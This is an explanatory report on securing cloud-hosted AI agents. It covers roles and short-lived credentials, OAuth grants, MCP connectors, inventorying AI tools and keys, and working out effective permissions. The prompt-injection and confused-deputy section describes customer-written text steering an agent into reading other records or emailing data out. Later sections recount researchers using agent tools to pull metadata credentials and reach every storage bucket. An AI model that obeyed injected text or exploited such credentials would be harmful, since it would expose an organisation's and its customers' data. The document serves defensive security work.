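# Permissions, third-party integrations and runtime monitoring in the security of cloud-hosted AI

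## How AI systems in the cloud get access to data

Cloud-hosted AI consists of models, agents and their data stores that run on a cloud provider's platform or as an online service. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions the agent can call to do things such as read a file, query a database or send mail. Organisations connect agents to their own mail, files and records because agents are of little use without data. Securing such a system depends largely on knowing which account the agent acts under and what that account can do.

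### One request, followed to the data

Suppose an employee on a company's support desk asks in a chat window what a customer ordered last month and whether there is an open complaint. The orders are in a database table in the company's cloud account, and the complaints are in Salesforce, an online customer-records service run by another company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a design that closely fits this case, *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, though its example involves sales and finance staff. AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents.

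The employee first signs in as herself to an identity provider, the service that manages the company's logins. The provider checks her credentials and returns signed tokens, which are strings that prove she logged in. The tokens also include her department.

The chat application forwards her question and a token to the agent's runtime, the software that hosts the agent. Before any agent code runs, the runtime checks the token's signature, expiry and issuer, and checks that her department is on the list of those allowed to use the agent. It then creates another token that binds her identity to the agent's. The protection this provides depends on the set-up, because the platform can also accept a user's identifier as a plain header. According to AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth*, the platform does not verify that identifier against any login, so a caller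 with permission to supply it could name another user.

The runtime combines the agent's standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the employee's question into one text and sends it to the model, which returns a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest as a loop in which the runtime runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task is complete or the loop reaches a step limit. The model does not check access itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's output as an input to authorisation and leaves the decision to the system around it.

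To read the orders, the agent's code sends the employee's identity token to the cloud's token service. That service checks the token's signature, expiry, issuer and intended recipient, then returns credentials that last fifteen minutes and are tagged with her department. The code therefore accesses the database under a role limited to one department. An access policy compares the tag with the key of the requested records and blocks access to other departments' orders, regardless of the model's request. The agent's own role has no access to the table.

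To retrieve the complaint, the platform exchanges proof of her login for a Salesforce token in her name, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules to her account. The agent passes both results to the model, which writes the reply.

AWS contrasts this with what it calls the traditional approach, in which the agent holds broad credentials and its own code filters the results. A bug in the filter or a manipulated model then exposes the whole table. The careful design still relies on one such filter, because AWS's document search cannot yet enforce the department limit through access policy. The agent's code has to add the limit to every search, and AWS suggests separate document stores where the separation must be strict.

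### Roles, service accounts and short-lived credentials

Non-human identities are accounts and roles that software uses instead of a person. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. In AWS, a role provides temporary credentials. Google uses the term "service account" for an account that belongs to an application rather than an individual. The application signs a request with a private key and receives an access token. No user has to consent, because the application is acting on its own behalf.

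A program can keep a permanent key in a configuration file, but anyone who copies the key can use it until somebody cancels it. Instead, cloud platforms let the owner attach a role to the virtual machine that runs the agent. The machine has a metadata service, reached at a local address, that issues temporary credentials for that role. The agent's code requests them when it needs them, so it never has to store a key.

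AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code inside the machine can also get credentials from the metadata service. The service does not distinguish between the agent's own code and a library that came with it. A copied credential stops working when it expires, but code still running in the machine can fetch a new one.

The attached role also covers everything the agent does. AWS notes that owners cannot narrow it for a single request in the runtime's settings, so the orders lookup needed a separate exchange for narrower credentials. The role's initial permissions can also be broad. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* advises customers against using in production the broad policies that its command-line tool generates.

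### How an OAuth grant works

Companies outside the cloud account often hold mail, files and customer records, and access to them commonly goes through OAuth, a standard that lets an outside application act on an account without having its password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) notes that under the older practice of sharing passwords, the application had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed. The user could cut off one application only by changing the password for all of them.

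Suppose the support desk connects an outside AI assistant to its mailbox. The grant then goes through these steps:

1. The assistant sends the user's browser to the authorisation server, which issues tokens for the mail service, along with a list of scopes. A scope states which kinds of data and actions the grant covers, such as reading mail.
2. The user signs in at that server, so the assistant never sees the password, and consents or refuses.
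3. The server returns a code through the browser. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token and, if the server allows it, a refresh token.
4. The assistant presents the access token with each request, and the mail service checks that the token is valid and covers what the assistant has asked for.
5. When the access token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token. The user need not be present.

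Scopes separate services, so a token for Google Calendar does not give access to contacts. But they are coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for sending mail does not specify the recipient or the task, and a scope for reading files does not specify which documents the task needs.

The refresh token is more valuable to a thief than the access token because it represents the full access that the user granted. It can also remain valid after a password change, because it records the user's consent, which OAuth deliberately keeps separate from the password. The IETF, which publishes the standard, allows authorisation servers to revoke refresh tokens after a password change but does not require them to.

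Providers differ in whether a password change ends an application's access. Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* distinguishes public clients from confidential clients, which can keep a secret of their own, typically because they run on a server. An AI vendor's online service would normally be a confidential client. When a user changes her own password, Microsoft revokes the password-based tokens of public clients but leaves those of confidential clients valid. Refresh tokens last 90 days by default for most applications, but each use brings a new one, so regular use can presumably extend access well past 90 days. If an administrator resets the password in the Azure portal, the confidential client's token stays valid, but a reset in the Entra admin centre revokes it. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, Google revokes both access and refresh tokens for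 applications that read mail, except those built on its Apps Script service.

Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes a further Microsoft mechanism, continuous access evaluation. Microsoft's identity service notifies the mail or file service of events such as a password change, and the mail or file service can then refuse an access token that has not yet expired. This does not change the table's entry for a confidential client's refresh token. The dependable remedy is for the user or an administrator to revoke the refresh tokens explicitly, which ends every kind in Microsoft's table.

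### Three ways outside code enters

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three parts: a host, which is the AI application; clients, which run inside the host; and servers, which offer tools and data. In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced in July, each request is self-contained and includes the client's name. The client supplies that name itself, so the name doesn't prove the client's identity, and a protected server has to rely on a token instead.

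Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must reject any token that was not meant for it. It must also not pass a client's token on to another service, and has to obtain a separate token if it needs that service. A server that ignored these rules could turn access to one tool into access to another. Token rules do not prevent the server's operator from seeing the arguments that the agent sends or controlling the text that comes back.

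A connector is a ready-made link between an AI service and a company's mail, files or customer records. It usually gets access through an OAuth grant. The vendor runs its code on its own machines, where the company cannot inspect it, and also keeps the refresh tokens. An attacker who steals those tokens from the vendor may not need to break into the company's own systems.

Software packages have the most direct access to the data, because developers build their code into the agent and it runs on the same machine with the same role. Skills, a newer kind of package, are written descriptions of how to do a task, and Pirch and colleagues note that some include their own programs. Reviewers cannot fully predict what an agent will do by reading a skill in advance, because the model selects which tools to call at run time, and the same skill can lead to different calls in different contexts.

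### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A customer wrote the complaint that the agent fetched from Salesforce, and the runtime appended it to the text that holds the company's instructions and the employee's question. If the customer included sentences addressed to the model, the model may act on them. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text where a model will read it in order to change what the model does. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents, which run in environments their users control, and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted text in this way. Warnings in the agent's instructions are weak protection because only the model applies them and later text can override them.

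The result is serious because the agent can become a confused deputy, an older term in computer security for a program that someone induces to use authority they lack themselves. The customer has no right to read other customers' orders, but the agent does while it works for the employee. If the agent looks up those orders at the customer's prompting, every token is genuine and every check succeeds. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation as well as a flaw in how models behave.

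The design in the walk-through limits the damage injected text can do. The text cannot give the agent access to another department's records, because the access policy does not depend on what the model has read. But the agent can still read whatever the employee can within the department, and if it also has a tool for sending email, it can send what it reads to an outsider. A reviewer who considers each of those permissions separately may think both are harmless.

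The confused deputy problem also arises without any language model. An agent platform has to take on a customer's role to run that customer's agent, and if the role trusts the platform unconditionally, someone else could make the platform use it. AWS therefore tells customers to name their own account, and preferably the specific agent, in the role's trust policy. MCP servers that relay requests to another company under one fixed identity face a similar problem, and the protocol requires them to get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

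### How three failures combine

Permissions determine which resources an attacker can reach through an agent. Third-party integrations increase the number of parties who can reach those resources, by holding a token, running inside the machine or supplying text that the model reads. Without monitoring, an attack goes unnoticed for longer.

Suppose the support agent's role can read every customer's orders because nobody had time to narrow it. The extra access does no harm while only safe code uses the role. Then a developer updates a package, and the new version contains code that fetches the role's credentials and copies the table. With a narrower role, the same package would have obtained one department's orders, or nothing. If the company logs changes to the table but not reads, the copying can continue until an outsider reports finding the data where it should not be.

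Unlike permissions and controls on third-party integrations, runtime monitoring does not stop the first records from leaving. It affects how many more leave and whether the company can later establish what it lost, though establishing the loss also depends on which identities are in the log. Surapani and colleagues describe chains of agents in which the last call carries a credential for the runtime but not for the user, so an investigator can see which machine acted but not on whose behalf.

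### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers publish a division of security duties between themselves and their customers, which they call shared responsibility. For agents on AgentCore, AWS is responsible for the physical and network infrastructure, the isolation between virtual machines, and the operating system's kernel. The customer is responsible for the agent's code and packages, for roles and access policies, for preventing prompt injection, and for making sure that skills come from trusted sources. The customer's application must also keep track of which user belongs to which session, because the platform does not enforce this.

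The division of responsibility between AWS and the customer depends on how the customer deploys the agent. If the customer uploads code directly, AWS patches the programming language's runtime until support for that runtime ends. A customer who supplies a container, a packaged image of the software, has to rebuild it with current patches. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, the division changes again when agents run on machines in the customer's own account.

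The two parties on AWS's list do not include an outside AI vendor. Some of the vendor's duties follow from the protocols. A vendor that holds OAuth tokens has to store them securely, and one that runs an MCP server has to check that each token was meant for that server. The vendor also chooses which scopes to request, and Google recommends requesting each one only when a feature needs it. Beyond that, the vendor's duties depend largely on its contract with the customer, who can see little of how the vendor carries them out. The customer can, however, refuse a scope at the start and revoke access later.

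## Finding the AI services, agents and connections in use

A company can refuse or revoke only the access it knows about. In a 2025 survey of organisations by Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, 87% of respondents used AI services and 25% could not see which ones were running in their environment (*State of AI in the Cloud 2026*, 2026).

An inventory takes several searches because no single system lists everything. The cloud account lists roles and agents but not the assistants that staff have connected to their mailboxes. The mail administrator can see those assistants but not the packages in the developers' code. One workable order is to start with the cloud account, where the provider keeps a list of resources, and finish with bought software, which the company has to ask the vendor about.

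### What to record for each item

Every entry needs an owner, a purpose, the identity that the item acts under, the data it can reach and an expiry date. These invented entries are for the support desk described earlier:

| Item | Owner | Purpose | Identity | Data it can reach | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Head of support | Answers questions about orders and complaints | The agent's role, plus the employee's own login | One department's orders; complaints the employee can open | Six months |
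| Outside AI assistant | Support team leader | Drafts replies to customers | OAuth grant from the shared mailbox | All mail in that mailbox | End of the vendor's contract |
| Key for a model provider | Developer of the chat application | Sends questions to the model | The key itself, which names no person | Whatever the provider's account stores | 90 days |
| AI feature in invoice software | Finance systems manager | Reads scanned invoices | The software's service account | The invoice folder | Contract renewal |

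The owner should be someone who can say whether the company still needs the item. The data column starts as an estimate based on the attached policies or scopes, because effective permissions take more work to establish. Effective permissions are everything an identity can do after accounting for all policies, limits and indirect routes.

The expiry date is the day by which someone must renew the entry or remove the access. A token's expiry can't be used for this, because a refresh token can extend access without anyone deciding to renew it.

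### Cloud services, agents and their roles

The search begins with every AI service in every cloud account and region, then covers the agents and document stores that run on each. Checking only the one service the company believes it uses is not enough. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) draws on scans of more than 1,200 organisations that use Orca's cloud security product. Of those with cloud AI services, 55.3% ran at least four types of service and 19.6% ran seven or more.

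Orca also reports that the average organisation using Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models and agents, has roughly 15 agents with cloud permissions. Orca counted 786 Bedrock agents in total, so the average covers only about 52 organisations (786 / 15). One or two heavy users could raise it considerably, so a company that finds only two agents has not necessarily missed any.

A provider's list of agents omits those that a team runs as ordinary programs. Such an agent appears in the cloud account as a virtual machine or container, and may have nothing marking it as AI. Wiz found self-hosted agents at 57% of organisations. Orca acknowledges that its own scans also have gaps. Its ranking of models comes from Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, so it omits Anthropic's Claude. Its count of document pipelines omits any that teams built outside Bedrock.

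The next step is to find every role whose trust policy, which lists who can assume the role, names an AI service, and to note when the role was last used. The search should include accounts where nobody runs AI. In Orca's data, the largest group of AI-related alerts concerned roles with unauthorised permissions over Bedrock's guardrails (its safety filters), and most of the organisations involved had not deployed Bedrock. Orca attributes this to broad policies that grant AI permissions nobody needs.

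Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had excessive permissions on roles that AWS's AI services could take on, including 13% where Tenable rated the excess as critical. Tenable sells cloud scanning and decides for itself what counts as excessive. The figures describe what the roles would allow, not actual breaches. Tenable's press release (2026), which gives no sample size, describes the same 18% as administrative permissions that organisations rarely audit, but a scan of permissions can't show how often anyone reviews them.

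Tenable (2026) also reports that 73% of default execution roles for SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and training models, and 70% of those for Bedrock agents are inactive. These are the standard roles under which the services run a customer's work, so the percentages may not hold for roles that a team writes for its own agents. Many of the inactive roles could be left over from trials.

Deleting an idle role that nobody needs removes permissions that an intruder could use, but the last-used date alone doesn't show whether a role is still needed. Tenable counts an administrative identity as dormant after 90 days, and by that test a role that runs only a year-end report would count as dormant while the company still needed it.

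Two Tenable sources define the same 52% figure differently. Tenable's blog post gives it as the share of non-human identities with critical excess permissions, while a Tenable marketing manager, in Information Security Buzz, gives it as the share of organisations that have such identities. The difference matters because a company with one such identity among a thousand would count towards the share of organisations but hardly affect the share of identities.

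### OAuth applications in Google and Microsoft tenants

Administrators of a tenant, an organisation's own area within Google's or Microsoft's online services, can list the outside applications that users have connected to it and the scopes each one holds. Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report* gives a median of 1,760 grants per company and a maximum of 14,337, so few teams could examine every grant closely. Material sells a product that monitors and revokes grants.

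Applications that hold wide scopes and have no recent use are a sensible place to start. Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) covers 22,332 applications in 21 Google tenants belonging to the company's customers. Nearly half (47.2%) had no recorded use in 90 days. About a quarter held at least one scope that Google classes as restricted, most often for Gmail or Drive.

Another 1,064 applications, which may overlap with those groups, had past users but no current ones, and 463 of them held sensitive or restricted scopes. Material's summary describes the 1,064 as holding live tokens for "users who no longer exist", but its fuller explanation also includes people who changed roles or stopped using the tool.

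Most of the AI tools in the same data arrived recently, but the data don't establish how fast. Material first observed 325 of 356 public AI applications on or after 1 January 2024. Material describes this as 91% appearing within 16 months, which would mean the period ended around April 2025, more than a year before the company published the analysis.

Each application's entry should include its publisher as well as its name. Material found an application called gamma.com.ai in several tenants, where users had mistaken it for the presentation tool Gamma. It also found live grants that gave Clockwise, an AI calendar assistant whose service had closed, read and write access to calendars and email. Material advises administrators to revoke a departing employee's grants separately, because suspending the account does not revoke them.

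The tenant's list does not show connections between two outside applications. If an employee links an AI note-taker to the company's project tracker, the tracker issues the token, and Google or Microsoft may have no record of it. In Security Point Break's *the app you forgot about is still reading your email* (2026), Aaron Parecki, a specialist in OAuth standards, calls this "a huge blind spot", because administrators see the link only if the application at the other end exposes it. The company therefore has to check the settings of its important applications one by one, starting with those that hold customer records.

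It is hard to say how many organisations do any of this. *Automating OAuth Grant Management* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a Material Security survey in which 45% of security leaders said they were neglecting OAuth applications and 33% said they relied on manual processes. Only 45 people answered, so the 45% is about 20 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. This sample was probably not random, because Material Security's chief executive describes what appears to be the same poll as a survey of the company's customers.

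Another of the survey's results was changed in a sponsored article in The Hacker News. Hutchinson reports that 80% of respondents rated automating this work as a significant or critical priority, but the article says that 80% consider unmanaged grants a significant or critical risk.

### Packages, MCP servers and stored keys

Searching the list of packages that each software project loads will find AI libraries and the kits that developers use to build MCP servers. Running containers need the same search, because they can include packages that the project's list does not name. An MCP server run by another company may leave no package, only an address in a configuration file, possibly on one developer's laptop.

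Orca reports that 56% of AI adopters have agent frameworks, which are packages for building agents. Finding a package doesn't show that anyone uses it or that it is safe to use. Learning whether an agent is running, and which data it reaches, requires tracing the package to a running program and that program's role.

The term "AI package" is also used loosely. Orca's list includes Pillow, a general image-handling library, which it found at 92.1% of organisations using AI. Tenable found at least one AI or MCP package at 70% of organisations, while Wiz found MCP servers alone at 80%. Tenable's category is broader but its figure is smaller, so the two companies must differ in their customers, dates or detection methods. Neither percentage is much use as a benchmark for a single organisation's own count.

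An API key is a string that lets a program use an online service, such as a model provider's. Keys need a separate search because a copied key can expose even a company that manages its roles carefully. In Orca's data, 94% of the organisations with Azure OpenAI still allowed access by key.

Scanners can look for keys in code, configuration files and cloud storage. They also have to search the history of each code repository, because a key that a developer deletes from the current version remains in earlier ones. Deleting a key from the code does not cancel it, so the owner must replace it at the provider. The provider's list of issued keys is a useful cross-check, but it will not include keys that employees obtained through personal accounts.

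Orca found at least one AI key in an insecure location at 29.5% of AI adopters, whereas Tenable found exposed AI keys in cloud data stores at 3% of organisations. Part of the gap arises because Orca's figure covers only AI adopters, which make up 51.5% of its organisations. As a share of all its organisations, the figure is about 15%. The remaining fivefold difference presumably comes largely from where each company looked and what it counted as exposed.

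### AI that arrives inside bought software

Some models enter a cloud account as part of another product. Wiz reports that 68% of organisations running self-hosted models get at least some of them through third-party software. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that 18% get them only this way. Wiz found self-hosted models at 63% of the organisations it studied, so the 18% corresponds to about 11% of the full sample. A security team at one of these organisations could ask every developer which models they had installed and still find none of the self-hosted ones.

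Wiz used configuration data and investigations from hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025, and it calls its figures lower bounds. Its web page puts the share of organisations running self-hosted models at 90%, but the report gives 63% for models and 90% for self-hosted AI software, a wider category. Wiz's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of AI in the Cloud Report* (2026) also gives 90% for software.

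A scan can find a model inside a product that runs in the company's own account. If the vendor runs the product on its own machines, there is nothing in the account to scan, and the company has to work from its list of suppliers. For each product that holds company data, the contract's owner can ask the vendor whether the product uses AI, which model provider receives the data, and whether the company can turn the feature off.

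The company should repeat those questions at renewal and when a vendor announces new features. A vendor that already has permission to read a mailbox can add an AI summary to its product without asking for a new scope, so no new consent would appear in the tenant's list.

### Unapproved tools and missing access controls

An employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot through a personal account creates no role, grant or package. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) recommends looking for this kind of use in network traffic, browser data, single sign-on logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Each of these sources has gaps, such as free accounts, which do not appear in expense claims.

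The best-known figures on unapproved AI come from IBM's annual Cost of a Data Breach study. According to IBM (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and analysed the results. Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) reports that unapproved AI tools were involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous year's share. Emerging Europe notes that each year's study uses a different sample, so the rise does not track the same companies over time. It also reports that 29% of organisations ran regular audits for unapproved AI.

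IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) found that 92% of organisations that reported a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper AI access controls. On its own, this figure does not show that missing controls led to the breaches, because there is no comparable figure for organisations that had no breach.

Suppose that 1,000 companies use AI and 100 of them suffer an AI breach. Suppose also that 92 of those 100 lacked access controls, as did 828 of the other 900. Then 92 of the 920 companies without controls had a breach, as did 8 of the 80 with controls. Both rates are 10%, so the controls made no difference in this example.

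Suppose instead that only 450 of the other 900 lacked controls. The breach rate would then be 17% (92 in 542) without controls and under 2% (8 in 458) with them, although the 92% figure is the same in both cases.

IBM's other figures allow a rough comparison between organisations that had an AI incident and those that reported none. Only 40% of the 602 organisations studied used access controls on AI models and data, so about 361 did not. Emerging Europe puts the share with an incident involving an AI model or application at 21%, or about 126 organisations. If 92% of those lacked controls, they make up about 116 of the 361. The other 245 or so are among the 476 organisations that reported no AI incident, so about half of that group lacked controls.

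If access controls help, we would expect a difference like the one between 92% and about half. But IBM may have asked the two questions differently, and some of the 476 may hardly use AI. People whose AI system has just suffered a breach may also judge its controls more harshly than they would have before. IBM's sample also contains no companies that avoided a breach altogether.

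## Working out and reducing what an agent can reach

To replace the inventory's estimate of the data an agent can reach, a reviewer first works out what the agent's own identity can do, accounting for other policies that can remove permissions the role's policy grants. The reviewer then searches every other identity the agent can use for permissions the role lacks.

### The agent's own permissions

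A permission pairs an action with a resource, such as reading the orders table, so a policy that allows three actions on four tables grants 12 permissions. The reviewer removes any permission that another policy denies, since a denial overrides a grant on both AWS and Google Cloud. They also remove any permission outside the permission ceiling, a separate limit that applies regardless of the identity's other policies and grants nothing by itself.

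own permissions = (allowed actions × allowed resources) − denials − anything outside the ceiling

Suppose the policy for the support agent's role allows reading, changing and deleting records in four tables: orders, refunds, invoices and payroll. Someone who read only that policy would count 12 permissions, but the agent has four. An organisation-wide rule denies deletion, which removes four permissions, and a ceiling limits the role to orders and refunds, which removes another four.

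Undercounting what an agent can reach is more dangerous than overcounting it. On AWS, a policy attached to a resource can also allow access, so the role's own policies may not list everything the agent can reach. On Google Cloud, an administrator can grant a role to every agent in a project (Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources) or in the whole organisation. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* gives a command that lists an agent's roles by searching the project's policy for the agent's service account. That search would miss a role granted on a single storage bucket, across the organisation, or to a group that includes the account.

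### Permissions reached through other identities

An agent may be able to take on another role, start another agent, or run code in a service that has its own role. A reviewer can draw this as a graph, with a point for each identity and resource and an arrow wherever one identity can use another. The agent's effective permissions are its own plus those of every identity it can reach by following one or more arrows.

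Suppose the support agent can also run a reporting program whose role allows it to read payroll data. The support agent's ceiling excludes payroll, but it limits only that agent's role. The reporting program sends requests under its own role, so the support agent's reach grows from four permissions to five, and the fifth is probably the most sensitive.

Some arrows grant more access than others. An agent that takes on a role gets all of the role's permissions, while one that can only send requests to another agent gets only what that agent will carry out. Counting all of the other agent's permissions therefore gives an upper limit on what the first can reach. This is a sensible basis for planning but may overstate what a particular attack would achieve.

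Developers and deployment tools belong in the graph too. BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, showed that anyone with permission to run commands in an AgentCore runtime can use that runtime's role. Someone who can create a runtime and assign it a role can also choose which role to use.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) adds arrows for influence, which run from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads. Agents that can message each other get arrows in both directions, because a reply can contain a prompt injection just as a request can. Such a graph would flag an agent that cannot open a sensitive file but can write to the ticket queue of another agent that can open it.

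Drawing every influence arrow could connect most of a company's agents, so Parisel keeps only arrows whose scores reach a threshold the company sets. The score for a shared resource comes from the largest distance between anything one agent can write and anything the other can read. Two resources are 1/2 apart if they have only the company in common, 1/8 if they share a division, and 1/32 if they also share a team. Parisel then multiplies the largest distance by a number between 1 and 2 for sensitivity.

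With these numbers, a link between divisions scores at least 0.5 and a link within one scores at most 0.25, however sensitive the data. A company whose worst exposure is inside its finance division would need a low threshold to see it. Parisel presents the graph as a way to find configurations worth examining, and does not treat an arrow as evidence that data flows along it.

The calculation assumes that the policies don't change. An agent that can edit policies can add arrows, and Parisel cites early work that found it generally hard to decide whether someone could ever acquire a given right this way. The practical answer is to stop agents from editing policies, or to count any agent that can edit them as an administrator.

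### Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine

Vertex AI Agent Engine is Google's service for hosting agents that customers build. *Double Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products, examined the account those agents use by default. The default account was a "service agent" (not an AI agent), which Google manages so that one of its services can work inside a customer's project.

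The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that obtained the service agent's credentials from the metadata service. Those credentials let them read the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project. The storage permissions they highlighted cover listing and reading, so the finding shows that files could be exposed, not that they could be changed.

The experiment establishes the blast radius, meaning everything an attacker can read or change once the agent's identity is compromised. Even if a developer had built an agent only to answer questions about one folder of product manuals, a malicious package in it would have had access to every bucket. The researchers controlled the agent's code from the start, so the experiment does not show how an outsider would get in. An attacker would first need a route such as a malicious package or a shared agent that somebody deploys without checking.

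The researchers also used the credentials to download Google's private container images, and they found deployment files that named a restricted Google bucket, which they could not open. Google told them that other controls prevent the service agent from altering the production images, so the finding does not show a way to tamper with other customers' agents.

The default OAuth scopes covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, which belong to Google Workspace, and customers could not edit them. But a request for Workspace data needs a matching permission as well as a scope. The service agent had no Workspace permissions by default, so the scopes alone did not give it access to that data. For storage, it had both the scope and the permission.

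Unit 42 still regards the scopes as a weakness, with some reason. If an administrator later gave the account access to Workspace data, the scopes would not limit that access. A reviewer should record the risk, but an inventory entry saying the agent can already read staff mail would be wrong.

Google responded by revising its documentation and advising customers to bring their own service account, replacing the default with one that has only the permissions the agent needs. It also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* shows that the service agent's role still includes permissions to list and read buckets and their contents. The role's description now adds that permission to create an agent implies read access to the project's storage objects.

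An administrator who lets a contractor create agents may also be letting the contractor read every file in the project's buckets. XM Cyber, another security company, found that the right to update an existing agent can also give access to the same service agent, and through it to storage, memories and chats. Google's description covers only the right to create an agent, so a reviewer should look for both rights.

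Google has since renamed the platform and introduced a separate identity for each agent, a launch covered in April 2026 by Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Google Cloud's earlier documentation, *Use agent identity with Vertex AI Agent Engine*, advised customers to use the feature only in test environments, but its *Set up the environment* page now recommends it. According to the same page, agents use the shared service agent by default, so a customer who makes no choice still gets the account with broad permissions.

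### Amazon's AgentCore starter toolkit

The AgentCore starter toolkit is a command-line tool that sets up an agent with a memory store, a repository for its container image, and a role. In April 2026 Unit 42 reported that the role applied to far more than the agent's own resources. Several of its permissions used a wildcard, which stands for every resource of a given type. These permissions let one agent read other agents' memory, download any container image in the account, start any other agent, and use any code interpreter (a service where agents run code the model has written). *AgentCore or AgentSore*, from another security vendor, Mitigant, describes wildcards in the same four areas.

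The role allowed access to every agent's memory store, but a request had to include the store's identifier. An attacker could get the identifier by using the role's permission to download images, because the researchers found it inside one. Without the image wildcard, the memory wildcard might have seemed tolerable, since the identifiers were hard to guess.

Unneeded access under the memory wildcard also grows quickly as agents are added. Suppose an account has 15 agents, about the average Orca reported for Bedrock users, and each agent has one memory store. If each agent's role allows access only to its own store, there are 15 pairs of an agent and a store it can read. With the wildcard, every agent can read all 15 stores, which makes 225 pairs, and the extra 210 give agents access to other agents' memory. With 30 agents, there would be 30 pairs under the scoped roles and 900 under the wildcard.

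The owner of one sensitive store may care more about the change in risk. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. With scoped roles, the human resources agent's memory has a 2% chance of being exposed this way. With the wildcard, compromising any of the 15 agents exposes it, so the chance rises to about 26% (1 − 0.98^15). Real compromises are unlikely to be independent, since agents often share packages, but with the wildcard the memory's safety still depends on the least protected agent in the account.

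The code interpreters add permissions in a different way, because each one runs under its own role. Suppose the support agent's role can read only orders, while the finance team's interpreter has a role that can read payroll and write to the folder of monthly reports. If the support agent can use any interpreter, it can read payroll and change the reports by running code in the finance team's. A search for roles with access to payroll would find the interpreter's role but not the support agent's. Limiting which interpreters the agent can use, or narrowing the finance interpreter's role, would reduce what the agent can reach.

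The permission to start other agents works similarly, except that the other agent has to carry out the request. If all 15 agents can start one another and one has an administrator's role, a reviewer should plan as though any of the other 14 might get it to perform an administrator's actions.

Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS in November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. It also told the researchers that the generated roles "should never be used in a production system".

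The published samples are now narrower. In AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, the sample role for an agent in a container has no permissions on memory stores, code interpreters or other agents, but it still lets the agent download images from every repository in the account within one region. The sample for an agent that a customer uploads as code has no image permissions, so the permissions a role needs depend partly on how the agent is deployed.

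The container sample also includes permission to supply an unverified user identifier, which would let the agent name another user. The same AWS page advises customers to deny that permission in production if their application has login tokens available.

AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit's own guide, directs new projects to a successor, the AgentCore CLI, and includes a sample role with the same wildcard on images. The role a tool creates in a particular account may differ from that sample, and existing roles don't become narrower when the documentation changes. A company that used the toolkit in 2025 has to read the roles in its own account to see what they allow.

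### Whether a warning is enough

The providers have reasons to start with broad permissions. New users may give up on a tool if their first agent fails for lack of access, and a provider cannot know which of a customer's buckets an agent will need. AWS points out that no single least-privilege policy for deployment fits every project. Narrowing an existing default could also break agents that customers already run.

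These reasons are weak for AgentCore's memory and image wildcards. The toolkit created the memory store and the image repository during the same set-up as the role, so it could have limited the role to those two resources without asking the customer anything. Google's storage permissions are easier to justify, since its service cannot identify the right bucket without the customer's input. But the default access for Google's newer agent identities covers little beyond logging, calling models and the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes, so an agent can evidently start on that platform without permission to read every bucket.

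A warning in the documentation also works only if the developer reads it at the right time. An agent with the broad role keeps working when it moves into production, and the developer who ran the tool may have left by then. Unit 42's two articles don't include a count of production agents that use these roles. Tenable found excessive permissions on AWS AI roles at 18% of organisations, which suggests that broad roles do persist, although it did not trace them to this toolkit.

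A warning is therefore adequate disclosure but a poor substitute for a safe default, particularly when the tool already has the information to write a narrower role. A provider that keeps the broad default could at least show the warning when someone deploys an agent, or make the generated role expire after a few weeks.

### Reducing the permissions

Giving each agent its own identity is a sensible first step, because narrowing a shared account's permissions to suit one agent can break the others. On Google Cloud, the effective-identity field in an agent's record shows whether the agent uses its own identity or a service account. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that an agent with its own identity gets tokens tied to the environment it runs in, so a thief cannot use a copied token elsewhere. Malicious code inside that environment could presumably still use the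 token, so the agent also needs narrow permissions.

Google Cloud suggests granting common permissions, such as logging and calling models, to all agents in a project at once and granting data access to each agent individually. This saves work, but if an administrator grants a data role to the whole group to fix one agent's error, every agent gets access to the data and the benefit of separate identities is largely lost.

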